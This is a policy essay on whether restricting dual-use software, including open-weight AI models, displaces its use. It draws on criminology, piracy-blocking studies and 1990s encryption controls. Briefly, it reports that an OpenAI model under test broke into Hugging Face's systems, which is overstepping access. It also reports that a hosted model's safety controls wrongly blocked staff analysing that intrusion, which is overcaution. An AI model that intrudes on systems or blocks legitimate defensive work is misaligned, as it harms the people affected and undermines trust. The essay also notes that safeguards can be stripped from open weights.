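# Does restricting dual-use software drive it underground? Evidence from past cases

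## The claim that restrictions drive software underground

Dual-use software has substantial legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. A program that scans a computer network for weak points can help the network's owner fix them or an intruder get in. Encryption protects both bank transfers and drug dealers' messages. Other examples are spyware, code that mixes many people's cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot trace them, design files for 3D-printed guns, tools that paste one person's face into a video of another, and large AI models. Governments, online platforms and police forces have tried for decades to limit who may make, publish, host, sell or use such software. Any such measure counts as a restriction, whether it is a statute, a platform's rule or a police raid.

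Critics of nearly every restriction on dual-use software argue that the software will move abroad, onto file-sharing networks or into criminal markets rather than disappear. They say that the authorities will no longer be able to watch it there, and that only people who obey the law will lose it. These are separate predictions, and some can come true without the others.

### Who makes the argument about AI

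In the summer of 2026 the objection became a standard part of the American debate about AI, and people applied it to two different kinds of model. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and run it themselves. In June the US Commerce Department imposed an export control (a rule requiring a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons) on two hosted models from the American company Anthropic, and lifted it about three weeks later. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its American rivals, and officials in Washington began to talk about keeping Chinese models out. Axios'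 *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on a list that would cut off American access without a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) described other ideas, including an emergency declaration restricting business with Chinese models and a ban on their use in government systems.

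The columnist Ivo Vegter made nearly the whole argument in the *Daily Friend*, a South African publication, a week after the June order. A criminal gang or a hostile intelligence service, he wrote, was never going to apply for a licence. He argued that rival models can do nearly the same work and are only weeks or months behind, and that refusing the technology to another country gives it the best possible reason to build its own. In his view, the control therefore reliably stops only the law-abiding, including security teams who would have used the model to find and repair flaws before an attacker did. The gap seems to be months rather than weeks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability.

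Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, reached the same conclusion as Vegter, citing the American encryption rules of the 1990s and a 2013 international attempt to control intrusion software as failed precedents. He acknowledged that controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China down, but argued that trained models are harder to control because they are files that can cross a border in seconds, whereas chips are heavy objects from a handful of factories.

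When the target shifted to Chinese open-weight models, the warnings were mostly that foreign suppliers would take over. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) had already predicted in June that limits on open models at home would push the rest of the world to adopt China's. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by early August, warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". A coalition of some 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that limits "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American startups, The Week reported. Some US senators made a related complaint about the government's handling of American models. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, said that unpredictable policy gives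 buyers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

Others make the argument about research itself. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) is an essay against a proposed prohibition on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. It adapts a gun lobby slogan to argue that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development could backfire, including that the work "may be driven underground" or shift to less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states. He calls such backfires quite plausible but doesn't quantify any of them.

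Many of these people have money at stake. The signatories of the July letter include Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with them even though his company sells hosted models and would gain from a ban on cheap downloadable rivals. In Anthropic's statement of late July, he wrote that barring American businesses from open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He does want tighter controls on chips and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

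### Four claims in one

Taken apart, the argument contains four claims:

1. Determined people still get the software.
2. Total use does not fall.
3. The use that remains is harder to see and more dangerous.
4. The cost falls on lawful users.

Few speakers assert all four claims. Vegter is sure that attackers get what they want and that restrictions hurt law-abiding people, but he says little about total use. The 200 companies claimed that the software would spread anyway and that startups would suffer. The Mindplex essay discusses the hidden danger most fully, but it is about a technology that does not yet exist.

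A hypothetical case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose 1,000 people in a small country use Keyring, a program that recovers lost passwords. Of these, 300 are system administrators who need it for their work, 600 are curious people who try it on a friend's or partner's account, and 100 are thieves. They all get it from one website, whose logs the police can read. The government then restricts Keyring, and one of three things happens.

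In one version, only licensed users may have Keyring, and administrators get a free licence within a day. Curious users find getting a licence too much trouble and stop using the program, while thieves share copies in private chat groups. In a second, the government closes the website, and all 1,000 users move the same afternoon to a site in the neighbouring country that offers the same program and publishes its download counts. In a third, Keyring runs on its maker's own server, the maker switches it off, and no other tool does the job.

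| What happens | Determined people still get it | Total use does not fall | What remains is harder to see | Lawful users bear a real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, with private copies among thieves | Yes | No: 1,000 falls to 400 | Yes | No, one day's wait |
| An open site abroad takes over | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The server goes off | No | No: 1,000 falls to 0 | Nothing remains | Yes |

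The 600 curious people are casual users, who give up when access becomes inconvenient. Committed users will spend time or money, or run a legal risk, to keep what they have. They do not necessarily have bad intent. An administrator whose job depends on Keyring may be as committed as a thief. Deterrence means that users stop and do not take up the activity elsewhere, as when the 600 give up. Displacement means that the activity continues through another supplier, as it does with the thieves, or in another place, or with a substitute, which is a different tool that does much the same job and that the restriction does not cover. Under the licence rule, the website loses 700 users and 100 of them reappear in the chat groups, so the displacement share is about 14%. With the open site abroad, it is 100%.

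Even if the remaining use is harder to see and each remaining user is more dangerous, total harm can fall. Suppose that before the licence rule each curious user broke into one account a month and each thief into two, for 800 break-ins altogether. Afterwards the thieves, no longer tracked by the website's logs, grow bolder and break into four accounts each, but the monthly total falls by half to 400. Someone who studied only the chat groups would wrongly conclude that the restriction had made things worse.

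All of these comparisons set the period after the restriction against the period before it. This is often misleading, because the effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If Keyring would have grown from 1,000 users to 1,300 without the rule, but had 1,000 a year after it, the rule kept 300 people from using Keyring, even though the number of users did not change. If Keyring was already going out of fashion, the rule may not have caused a fall in use. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and much of the disagreement about past cases comes from different guesses about it.

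### An answer from the other side

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea but wants the government to outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights.

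His first reply is that people said the same about guns, and governments around the world banned them anyway, which improved public safety. He adds that laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material also leave only "bad actors" doing what they forbid, and nobody treats that as a reason to repeal them. He also argues that anyone using a dangerous open model has to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He concedes that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, but says this would make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else on the dark web.

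MacCarthy and Peng are mostly talking about different people. Peng has committed users in mind, while MacCarthy is thinking of ordinary companies, which are casual users because they will not break the law to save money on software. Both can be right, as in the licence version of the Keyring case. They disagree only over whether a committed user can get a dangerous model without going through a company that American law can reach. Peng has the stronger argument for a model that is already public, because anyone who downloaded the weights before the ban still has them, and hosts outside the United States can go on offering them. MacCarthy concedes much of this when he says that the real enforcement problem lies with offshore facilities and with companies and customers beyond American jurisdiction, and he looks to cooperation with China for a remedy. His case is stronger for a model that its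 developer has not yet released.

### Three things that people call underground

One useful definition of underground software is software that people supply or use where authorities and outside observers can barely see it. People in the AI debate apply the word, or the worry behind it, to at least three situations.

Restricted users most often turn to a supplier operating openly abroad. Notebookcheck explained in July 2026 that a US ban on Chinese models would bind American companies and citizens, but Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen would stay reachable through their own apps and websites. Customers who now use them through American intermediaries would have to reach them another way. These suppliers have names, offices and price lists, so using them is displacement rather than a move underground. Lambert and Xu, like Microsoft's fellow signatories, fear that America will lose customers and influence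 to a foreign rival, which is a serious concern about competition.

When private users share copies on disks, in group chats or over peer-to-peer networks, there is no supplier to shut down and nobody counts the copies. Even the signatories of the open letter acknowledge that modified versions of released weights "are difficult to trace or reverse". The copies may also lack the original's safety controls, which MacCarthy acknowledges people can sometimes strip from an open model in minutes.

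Sellers in a criminal market must advertise, take payment and keep their customers, so they cannot hide completely from the police. An undercover officer can find them the same way buyers do. The need for payment is also a weakness that free file sharing does not have.

The Mindplex essay also conflates all of this with secret state programmes, which have no customers or copies in circulation and would be hidden even without a ban. Amodei says that perhaps the most dangerous model of all would be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. Western restrictions on published software would neither cause nor stop such a project.

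### Files, services and the places where a restriction can act

How far software can escape a restriction depends first on whether it is a file or a service. A service needs a running server, so its provider can refuse requests, keep logs, cut off customers, or shut it down for everyone, as Anthropic did to comply with the June order. A file works for anyone who has a copy. Its author can stop publishing and improving it but cannot reach copies already distributed.

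Open-weight models are files, but both sides tend to overlook how large those files can be. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to download on a fast one-gigabit connection and need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Cody's "seconds" is therefore wrong for the largest models, though a six-hour download will hardly discourage a criminal gang. Hardware is the main obstacle. As Hedlin notes, some open-weight models require specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Many people therefore use large open models through a cloud company, and restricting that company affects them much as restricting the provider of any hosted model would.

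In July 2026, a provider's restriction led a lawful user to switch to a foreign model. An OpenAI model under test had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's staff turned to an American hosted model to help analyse the intrusion. According to Just Security, that model's safety controls misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The staff then did the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company z.AI, which they ran on their own machines. This single case doesn't show how often such switches happen.

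Restrictions can act at several points between the software's author and its user. A government can require a licence or a test before the author publishes. Timing matters because Amodei and his opponents agree that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. A rule can also make a website delete a file, a cloud company decline to run it, or a search engine remove its listing. Removing the listing leaves the software online, so it will put off casual users but hardly anyone else. Payment firms can refuse a seller's business, which hurts a paid hacking service but doesn't affect a free download.

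Restrictions on users work by threatening a penalty or the loss of something valuable. In July 2026 Senator Cotton proposed extending existing federal bans on DeepSeek to other Chinese models and forbidding all government contractors to use them, which would put pressure on firms with contracts to lose. For dual-use software, how such rules define the forbidden act matters a good deal. Vegter recalls a South African cybercrime bill that would have outlawed mere possession of tools for unlawful access. After critics pointed out that defenders need the same tools, the drafters limited the offence to people who intend to commit a crime with them. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues for the same principle in AI, under the motto "conduct, not code". He thinks the government should prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, and choose what it buys, but should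 not bar private companies from running weights that anyone can download.

The last point is hardware, which Amodei relies on most. A file that needs a room full of scarce chips is of little use without them, so a government that controls the chips also has some control over the software. That control weakens as models shrink. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but its companion site concedes that the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and fail sooner if people could one day train powerful AI on widely available consumer hardware. In that case, the site says, researchers might meanwhile start an underground network for sharing results.

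## Theory and reviews: how often restricted activity moves elsewhere

Criminologists have spent decades testing the claim that measures such as window locks and car park cameras only move crime around, and people now make the same claim about software bans. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, part of a manual for crime analysts, lists five ways crime could move: to another place, time, target or method, or to another kind of crime. The important ones for software are place (a host abroad) and method (a substitute tool).

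### Why criminologists expected crime to move

The expectation of full displacement came from theories that criminals have a fixed urge to offend, caused by upbringing or character, or a fixed income to keep up. If so, a locked door changes only where they offend. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like water that rises elsewhere when pushed down. In 1994 Hesseling, a researcher at the Dutch Ministry of Justice, complained that critics who called prevention useless for this reason relied mostly on assumptions and value judgments.

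Rational-choice theory focuses instead on the offence. A thief compares the effort, risk and reward of a particular act, usually in a hurry and with poor information. If a new lock makes the act more trouble than it is worth, the thief will move on only if another opportunity looks worthwhile, and often none does. The criminologist Nick Tilley argued that if everyone removed every lock and alarm tomorrow, crime would surely rise, so adding them must have lowered it. This is a good argument against total displacement, but it doesn't show how much displacement to expect in a given case.

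Whether offenders move elsewhere depends a lot on who they are. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals, addicts and people who offend for money are more likely to carry on than opportunists, and all of them tend to stick to places and methods they know. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers learned that many of the women had worked there only because it was an easy way to make money, and many of them gave it up.

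A restriction can also reduce crime in places it does not cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. Offenders may not know where the restriction applies, or may decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the effort.

### How often researchers found displacement

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting, such as by improving locks or lighting. The evaluations included about 570 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

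The 26% is the share of checks in which reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains, not the share of crime that moved. A check counts the same whether a tenth of the crime moved or all of it. Guerette and Bowers had the data to compare amounts of crime for only 13 of the evaluations. In those, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

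The checks are also uneven. Almost half concerned movement to another place, and only 49 concerned a change of method, the closest equivalent in street crime to switching tools. Of those 49, 11 (22%) showed a change. One better-designed study followed burglars' methods over time. After a scheme gated the alleys behind a group of houses, burglars gradually turned to front doors and other ways in, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

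Reviews of policing studies have reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies and could calculate effects for 16. Crime fell in the targeted areas and, if anything, fell slightly in neighbouring areas, though the neighbouring decrease could be due to chance. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at areas larger than crime hot spots, up to whole cities and states, which are closer in scale to a national ban. Displacement was again uncommon, but none of their studies was a randomised experiment. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, compared 17 systematic reviews and concluded that place-based strategies do not substantially displace crime to nearby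 areas. Several of those reviews draw on the same studies, so they provide weaker support than 17 independent reviews would.

Counting by study gives a higher figure for displacement. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found at least some. Any sign of movement in a study was enough to count, so this percentage is likely to be higher than one that counts each check separately. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of 33 studies (91%), but that figure probably partly reflects researchers' habit of writing about diffusion mainly when they have seen it.

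The largest experiment supports the sceptics. The city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) found modest and imprecise effects on the treated streets, while crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to streets nearby. Its estimates rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, though it found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. Another version of the working paper suggests that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. Someone looking for a hacking tool usually has a sustained motive, so Bogotá's property crime is probably a better guide to software misuse than its violent crime.

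These findings cover only movement that researchers could see, and most evaluators watched the adjoining streets for a short time. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that offenders may have gone to a jurisdiction that shares no data, or switched to something hard to detect, such as internet fraud. In most of these studies, a move underground would have looked like a success.

### Measuring how much moved

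To estimate the amount, the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003:

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the amount of activity at the restricted place, B is the amount at neighbouring places where it might move, and C is the amount at a comparison place that the restriction does not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the restriction. Dividing by C removes the general trend, so the denominator measures how far A fell relative to that trend, and the numerator measures how B changed relative to it.

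Suppose a government restricts a program on one website. Weekly uses there (A) fall from 1,000 to 400, and uses at similar sites (B) rise from 500 to 740. Use in a comparison country (C) stays at 1,000. The change in B relative to C is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, the change in A relative to C is 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60, and dividing the first by the second gives a quotient of −0.4. The restricted site lost 600 uses and 240 of them reappeared elsewhere, so the displacement share is 40%. A quotient below −1 would mean the similar sites gained more uses than the restricted site lost. A positive quotient would mean use also fell at the similar sites, which is called diffusion.

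The answer is sensitive to C. With the same figures for A and B, the displacement share would be 17.5% if use in the comparison country had grown by a fifth, to 1,200, and 85% if it had shrunk by a fifth, to 800. Demand for software can easily change that much in a year, so two analysts who choose different comparison countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same ban.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied the measure to five redeveloped housing sites. The Washington results consistently showed diffusion across different areas and periods, while the Milwaukee results were mixed, with some showing displacement. Cahill recommends the quotient for its simplicity but stresses that it is only descriptive and cannot by itself show that the restriction caused the change, or that the change was more than chance.

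B is harder to define for software. The areas next to a housing estate can be found on a map, but users of a restricted program could move to any website, chat group or rival tool. If they move somewhere the researchers didn't count, the quotient makes the restriction look more effective than it was.

### What a ban does to the price

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) models how the effects of drug prohibition depend on the elasticity of demand, which is how much buyers cut back when the price rises. Enforcement raises the price because dealers risk prison and spend money avoiding it, and they pass these costs on to buyers. Suppose the price rises by 10%. If buyers then buy 15% less, their total spending falls by about 6.5%. If they buy only 2% less, it rises by about 8%, and the extra money goes into smuggling and evasion. The less elastic demand or supply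 is, the more it costs society to reduce consumption further.

In *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods*, which they later revised, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2004) concluded that when demand is inelastic, enforcing a prohibition is worthwhile only if consumption has negative value for society, not merely less value than it has for the user. They added that taxing a legal drug might reduce use more than the best possible enforcement of a ban, even allowing for producers who go underground to avoid the tax. Dual-use software as a whole seldom has negative social value, because its lawful users benefit from it. Particular uses do, so the argument favours restrictions that apply to some users and not others.

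Unlike drugs, software that circulates as a file takes almost no effort to copy. Seizing a shipment of cocaine reduces the supply, but one willing host with a single copy of a file can supply everyone who wants it.

A ban on a file, then, acts mainly on users. They must spend time searching, may run a legal risk, and cannot be sure that a copy from a stranger is genuine and free of malware. Each user carries on if the program is worth more to them than this trouble, so the ban's effect depends on how easily people give up and need not grow with its severity. Suppose half the users would put up with up to ten minutes of extra trouble and the other half with up to a week. A ban that adds an hour of trouble would drive away half of them, and one that adds two days would drive away no more.

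### Blocking one piracy site, then 53

Britain's blocking of film piracy sites is an unusually direct test of whether restricted activity moves elsewhere. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, with about 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 other video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The films stayed online. Users could switch to a site that was not blocked, find a copy of a blocked site at a new address, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

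Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing. The records covered 24,620 individuals for 2014 and ten groups of users for the earlier blocks. The blocks affected almost everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group to use as a control, so they checked whether people who had visited the blocked sites most often changed their behaviour more than people who had seldom or never visited them.

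| Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (2012) | Rose at other torrent sites, which index peer-to-peer downloads | Rose | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites (2013) | Fell at file-storage sites, no fall at torrent sites | Rose | Rose 8% |
| 53 sites (2014) | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

Even the 2012 result shows only partial displacement. In the group that had used The Pirate Bay most, visits to it fell from 231 to 12 per person per month, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, making up only about a tenth of the loss. People may have downloaded just as much in fewer visits, though, and the data do not show what they downloaded.

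The larger blocks probably worked by making films harder to find. Danaher and colleagues considered whether the blocks had instead frightened people away from piracy, but fear should have reduced visits to every kind of piracy site. In 2013 visits fell only at the file-storage sites, and many of the blocked sites had been lists of links to films stored there.

Legal services gained slightly. The affected users made roughly one extra paid visit every four to six months. People who had used the blocked sites and had no subscription became only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take one out.

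Other countries' experience fits the idea that the number of outlets matters. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blocking The Pirate Bay brought no lasting fall in piracy. After German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular collection of links, new link sites replaced it. Closing Megaupload, by contrast, removed the stored files themselves, more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and Hollywood's digital revenue rose 6.5–8.5%. Effects on users can also fade. Music sales in Sweden rose 36% after a 2009 law made it easier to take file-sharers to court, but returned to normal after six months, when enforcement had slackened.

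Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each block, which is too short to tell whether people eventually found new sites. Their research centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted gifts from the American film industry's trade association. A 2024 follow-up by Danaher and three co-authors again found that blocking raised legal viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees the right to publish even if the studios dislike the results.

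### From burglars and film pirates to dangerous software

Both literatures contradict the claim that restrictions never reduce total use. Many people stop when something becomes inconvenient, even if a determined person could get around the obstacle in minutes. The piracy studies add that closing one outlet among many does little, which may also apply to programs hosted on dozens of sites.

The comparison with piracy could overstate or understate how well restrictions on dual-use software work. Many pirates had an attractive legal alternative because Netflix had just arrived in Britain. Someone who wants to break into an ex-partner's email has no lawful service to turn to, and may either search harder for an unlawful one or give up.

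How often users return also matters. Film pirates want something new every week, so a block hinders them repeatedly. Customers of attack-for-hire services and members of deepfake forums also return, so they are more like film pirates than like someone who downloads a gun file once and keeps it.

The biggest difference is how harm is spread among users. One pirated film does about as much damage as another, so if piracy falls by 90%, the harm falls by roughly as much. But if 10,000 people use a dangerous program and ten of them do nearly all the damage, a ban could make everyone else quit while those ten find another copy. The displacement share would be 0.1%, but the damage would hardly fall.

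## Product surveys and server scans: the 1990s controls on encryption exports

Cody called the American encryption rules of the 1990s a failed precedent, repeating an argument the software industry had made while the rules were still in force. The industry relied on long lists of foreign products that did the same job. Officials replied that few people were using those products, and the lists did not show how many were. Fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers scanning the internet found that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak encryption that companies had built to comply with them.

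### What the rules controlled

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were once armies, diplomats and spies, so American law classed it as a munition. Anyone selling an encryption product abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 briefing for Congress, the department did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere, and courts could not review its decision to treat a product as a munition.

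No law limited the use or import of encryption inside the United States. The export rules plainly covered a disk mailed overseas, but it was unclear whether they covered a program that a foreigner downloaded from an American website. In 1994 the State Department advised one lawyer that a site could offer such a program if it kept the program in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and gave the current name in a notice saying that the software was for Americans and Canadians only.

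The government loosened the controls in stages. Under a 1992 agreement with software publishers, companies could easily export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and American-owned firms overseas could usually get stronger encryption. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods, and raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to add key recovery within two years. In key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. The government dropped the key-recovery condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength, after one technical review, to nearly anyone outside seven countries it had listed as sponsors of terrorism.

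*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a National Research Council committee drawn from law, intelligence and computer science, concluded that the controls had two purposes: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government watch and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread in the long run, so the eventual spread of strong encryption doesn't prove that the controls failed. Judging the controls requires knowing how long they delayed that spread, for whom, and what harm they did.

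### Forty bits and fifty-six

An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and the same computer would need about 2,300 years. On average, a search finds the right key halfway through.

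Computers soon far exceeded a million guesses a second. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later another 40-bit key was broken in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The same equipment would still have needed about 26 years to search for a 56-bit key. But Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (1998) describes a $210,000 machine, built for the purpose, that broke one in 56 hours in July 1998.

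Keys of 128 bits, which most people meant by "strong" encryption, were far too long to break by trying every possible key. Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand and wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, calculated that a billion processors, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all. By the late 1990s, the exportable versions protected customers against little more than casual snooping. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and supposed the limit was a political compromise.

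### The PGP case

The best-known attempt to enforce the rules concerned Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email and files with 128-bit keys. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers abroad. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Stephen Walker (1993), a former NSA employee who ran a computer security company, told a House subcommittee that October that PGP was already widely available worldwide. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason.

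In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code (the form of a program that people can read and edit) as a printed book. The government did not enforce the export rules against books, so people abroad could buy one, scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

American courts disagreed about whether source code counts as speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department's rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the government kept enforcing them while it considered challenging the ruling.

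The controls on PGP did not stop people who were willing to take some trouble to get it, but nobody counted how many did. Wolfe reported only that many believed PGP to be the most widely used encryption software in the world. The National Research Council's committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such a program. It thought these programs were less of a threat to the NSA than encryption built into ordinary software, because separate security programs are less convenient and people use them less.

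### Lists of foreign products

The industry's lists began with a count that the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, commissioned in 1993. Walker testified that his company's researchers had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries, 123 of which used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's 56-bit method. They had also ordered and received DES products from four countries. An official had already objected that the existence of such products proved little and that what mattered was their effect on the market. Walker answered that in similar cases the Commerce Department asked only whether a foreign product existed.

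The most influential count came six years later from George Washington University. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, started from the list that Walker's company had maintained until December 1997, when it contained 656 foreign products. They posted requests for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. In three weeks they found another 149 products, bringing the total to 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES. They judged that foreign and American products were, on average, comparable in quality.

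The survey came out on 10 June 1999, the day of a Senate hearing on a bill to loosen the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, partly funded it, and two of its five writers worked for Network Associates, a security company that then owned PGP. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff noted that morning that the survey contained no evidence of how much people abroad used encryption. His article is in the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002).

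A list funded by interested parties can still be accurate, and anyone could check whether the products on it existed. The growth in the number of products is less reliable, because it depends partly on how hard people looked. Mexico's total rose from one product to six when the researchers came across a single company that sold five.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise during a later debate over whether governments should require a way into encrypted products. They asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched app stores and other lists.

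| Count | Foreign products | Countries outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1993 | 264 | 21 |
| Walker's company, 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | 805 | 35 |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 546 | 54 |

Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list in 2016. Schneier and colleagues attributed this to how quickly the whole internet industry changes. They also found that some projects could move between countries. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it from France, Germany and Tanzania.

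Every assessment was weakest on product quality. Schneier and colleagues judged it from marketing material. Hoffman and colleagues drew on products that Network Associates' researchers had bought or downloaded over the years, and published no test results. The government based its view that American encryption was better on the whole on a classified study of 28 foreign products, and Wolfe complained that the analysis was blacked out in the public copies. The National Research Council's committee looked at brochures and manuals and found some alarming designs, including a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one that came with a "super-password" from the manufacturer. But the committee had no reason to think that specialised American products were better. A reviewer for *Macworld*, who was not a cryptographer, had opened "protected" files from four of eight popular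 American programs in under two hours.

The lists show that by 1999 a determined buyer could get strong encryption without dealing with an American company. Some buyers would have ended up with badly designed products, but several foreign products used published methods that cryptographers had examined closely, such as the Swiss cipher IDEA.

The product surveys don't establish that the American controls created the foreign industry. Foreign cryptographers submitted ten of the fifteen candidates for the new American encryption standard, so the skill clearly already existed abroad. Hundreds of foreign products were also on sale in 2016, long after the controls had stopped hindering American sellers.

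### Customers who went to foreign firms

A few foreign firms clearly gained from the controls. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that added strong encryption to American browsers limited to 40-bit keys. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, according to a 1998 report by an advisory group to the US government. Encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue. Brokat had entered the market with encryption and then sold its customers other products, so American companies lost more than encryption sales.

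Other firms used the controls as a selling point. Baltimore Technologies in Ireland sold a program that routed web traffic around the 40-bit limit and told customers they needed it because of that limit. Cybernetica, in Estonia, assured customers that Estonian law let it export strong encryption to almost any country.

In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned that American security software sold for export was too weak to rely on, and the country's Central Vigilance Commission replied that it might require all Indian financial institutions to buy their security software domestically. The US government's push for key recovery further damaged trust in American products, because foreign officials and competitors told customers that every one of them had a back door.

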